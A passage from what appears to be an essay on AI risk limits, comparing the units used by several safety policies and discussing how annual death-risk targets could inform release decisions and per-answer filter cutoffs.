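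The next table compares the units and lists what each rule would need before anyone could compare it with an annual target.

| Rule | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| British boundary | One person's risk of death per year | Nothing |
| NRC goals | Added risk as a share of background risk | The background death rate |
| Many company safety policies | What a model can do, or harm described in words | A probability and a number of deaths |
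| Anthropic's guidance for Claude | The share of people asking who could misuse the answer | The number of people asking, their chance of success and the deaths that would follow |
| *Safety from Honesty* | Added log-odds of a chosen harm | The background probability and the number of deaths |
| Bajaj's failure budget | Weighted failures per 1,000 requests | The number of requests and the chance that a failure kills |

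The one-in-a-million figure in Anthropic's guidance happens to match the annual target, but it is the share of people asking who are dangerous, while the target is for deaths per year. If ten million people ask, ten of them are dangerous, and if each could use the answer to kill 1,000 people, up to 10,000 could die. The toll would probably be zero if the most they could do with the answer was pick a neighbour's lock.

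### Informing a decision without determining it

Koessler and colleagues think AI companies should set risk limits anyway, but should not yet follow them automatically. A company that fixes its limit in advance can't decide after seeing an estimate that the risk is acceptable, but it then has a reason to produce a low estimate. To make it harder to underestimate the risk deliberately, they suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much AI helps with obtaining the material and another how much it helps with releasing it.

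Exceeding the limit would not necessarily stop a release. It might oblige the company to run further tests or to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to block the release. Experts in the later survey similarly agreed that risk limits should inform release decisions, with an average score of 1.22, but were neutral on average, at 0.00, about a strict rule against releasing a system above the limit. Schuett and colleagues attribute the neutral score mainly to unreliable methods of estimating risk.

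Caputo and colleagues add that limits should include a safety margin, with a wider margin where estimates are less certain or the harm is more severe. Where the uncertainty is too large for a number to be useful, they propose that companies describe specific scenarios and decide in advance how to respond as each begins to look possible.

These proposals concern decisions about whole systems, which a board can discuss for weeks. A filter has to release or refuse each answer within seconds, so it needs a strict rule. The annual target can still help set that rule and show when to reconsider it. For example, a provider with a budget of 160 expected deaths might have to notify the regulator if its running estimate reached 80 by the end of March. The regulator could then demand a lower cutoff, ask for better evidence about the answers that contributed most to the estimate, or conclude that the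 estimates were too high.
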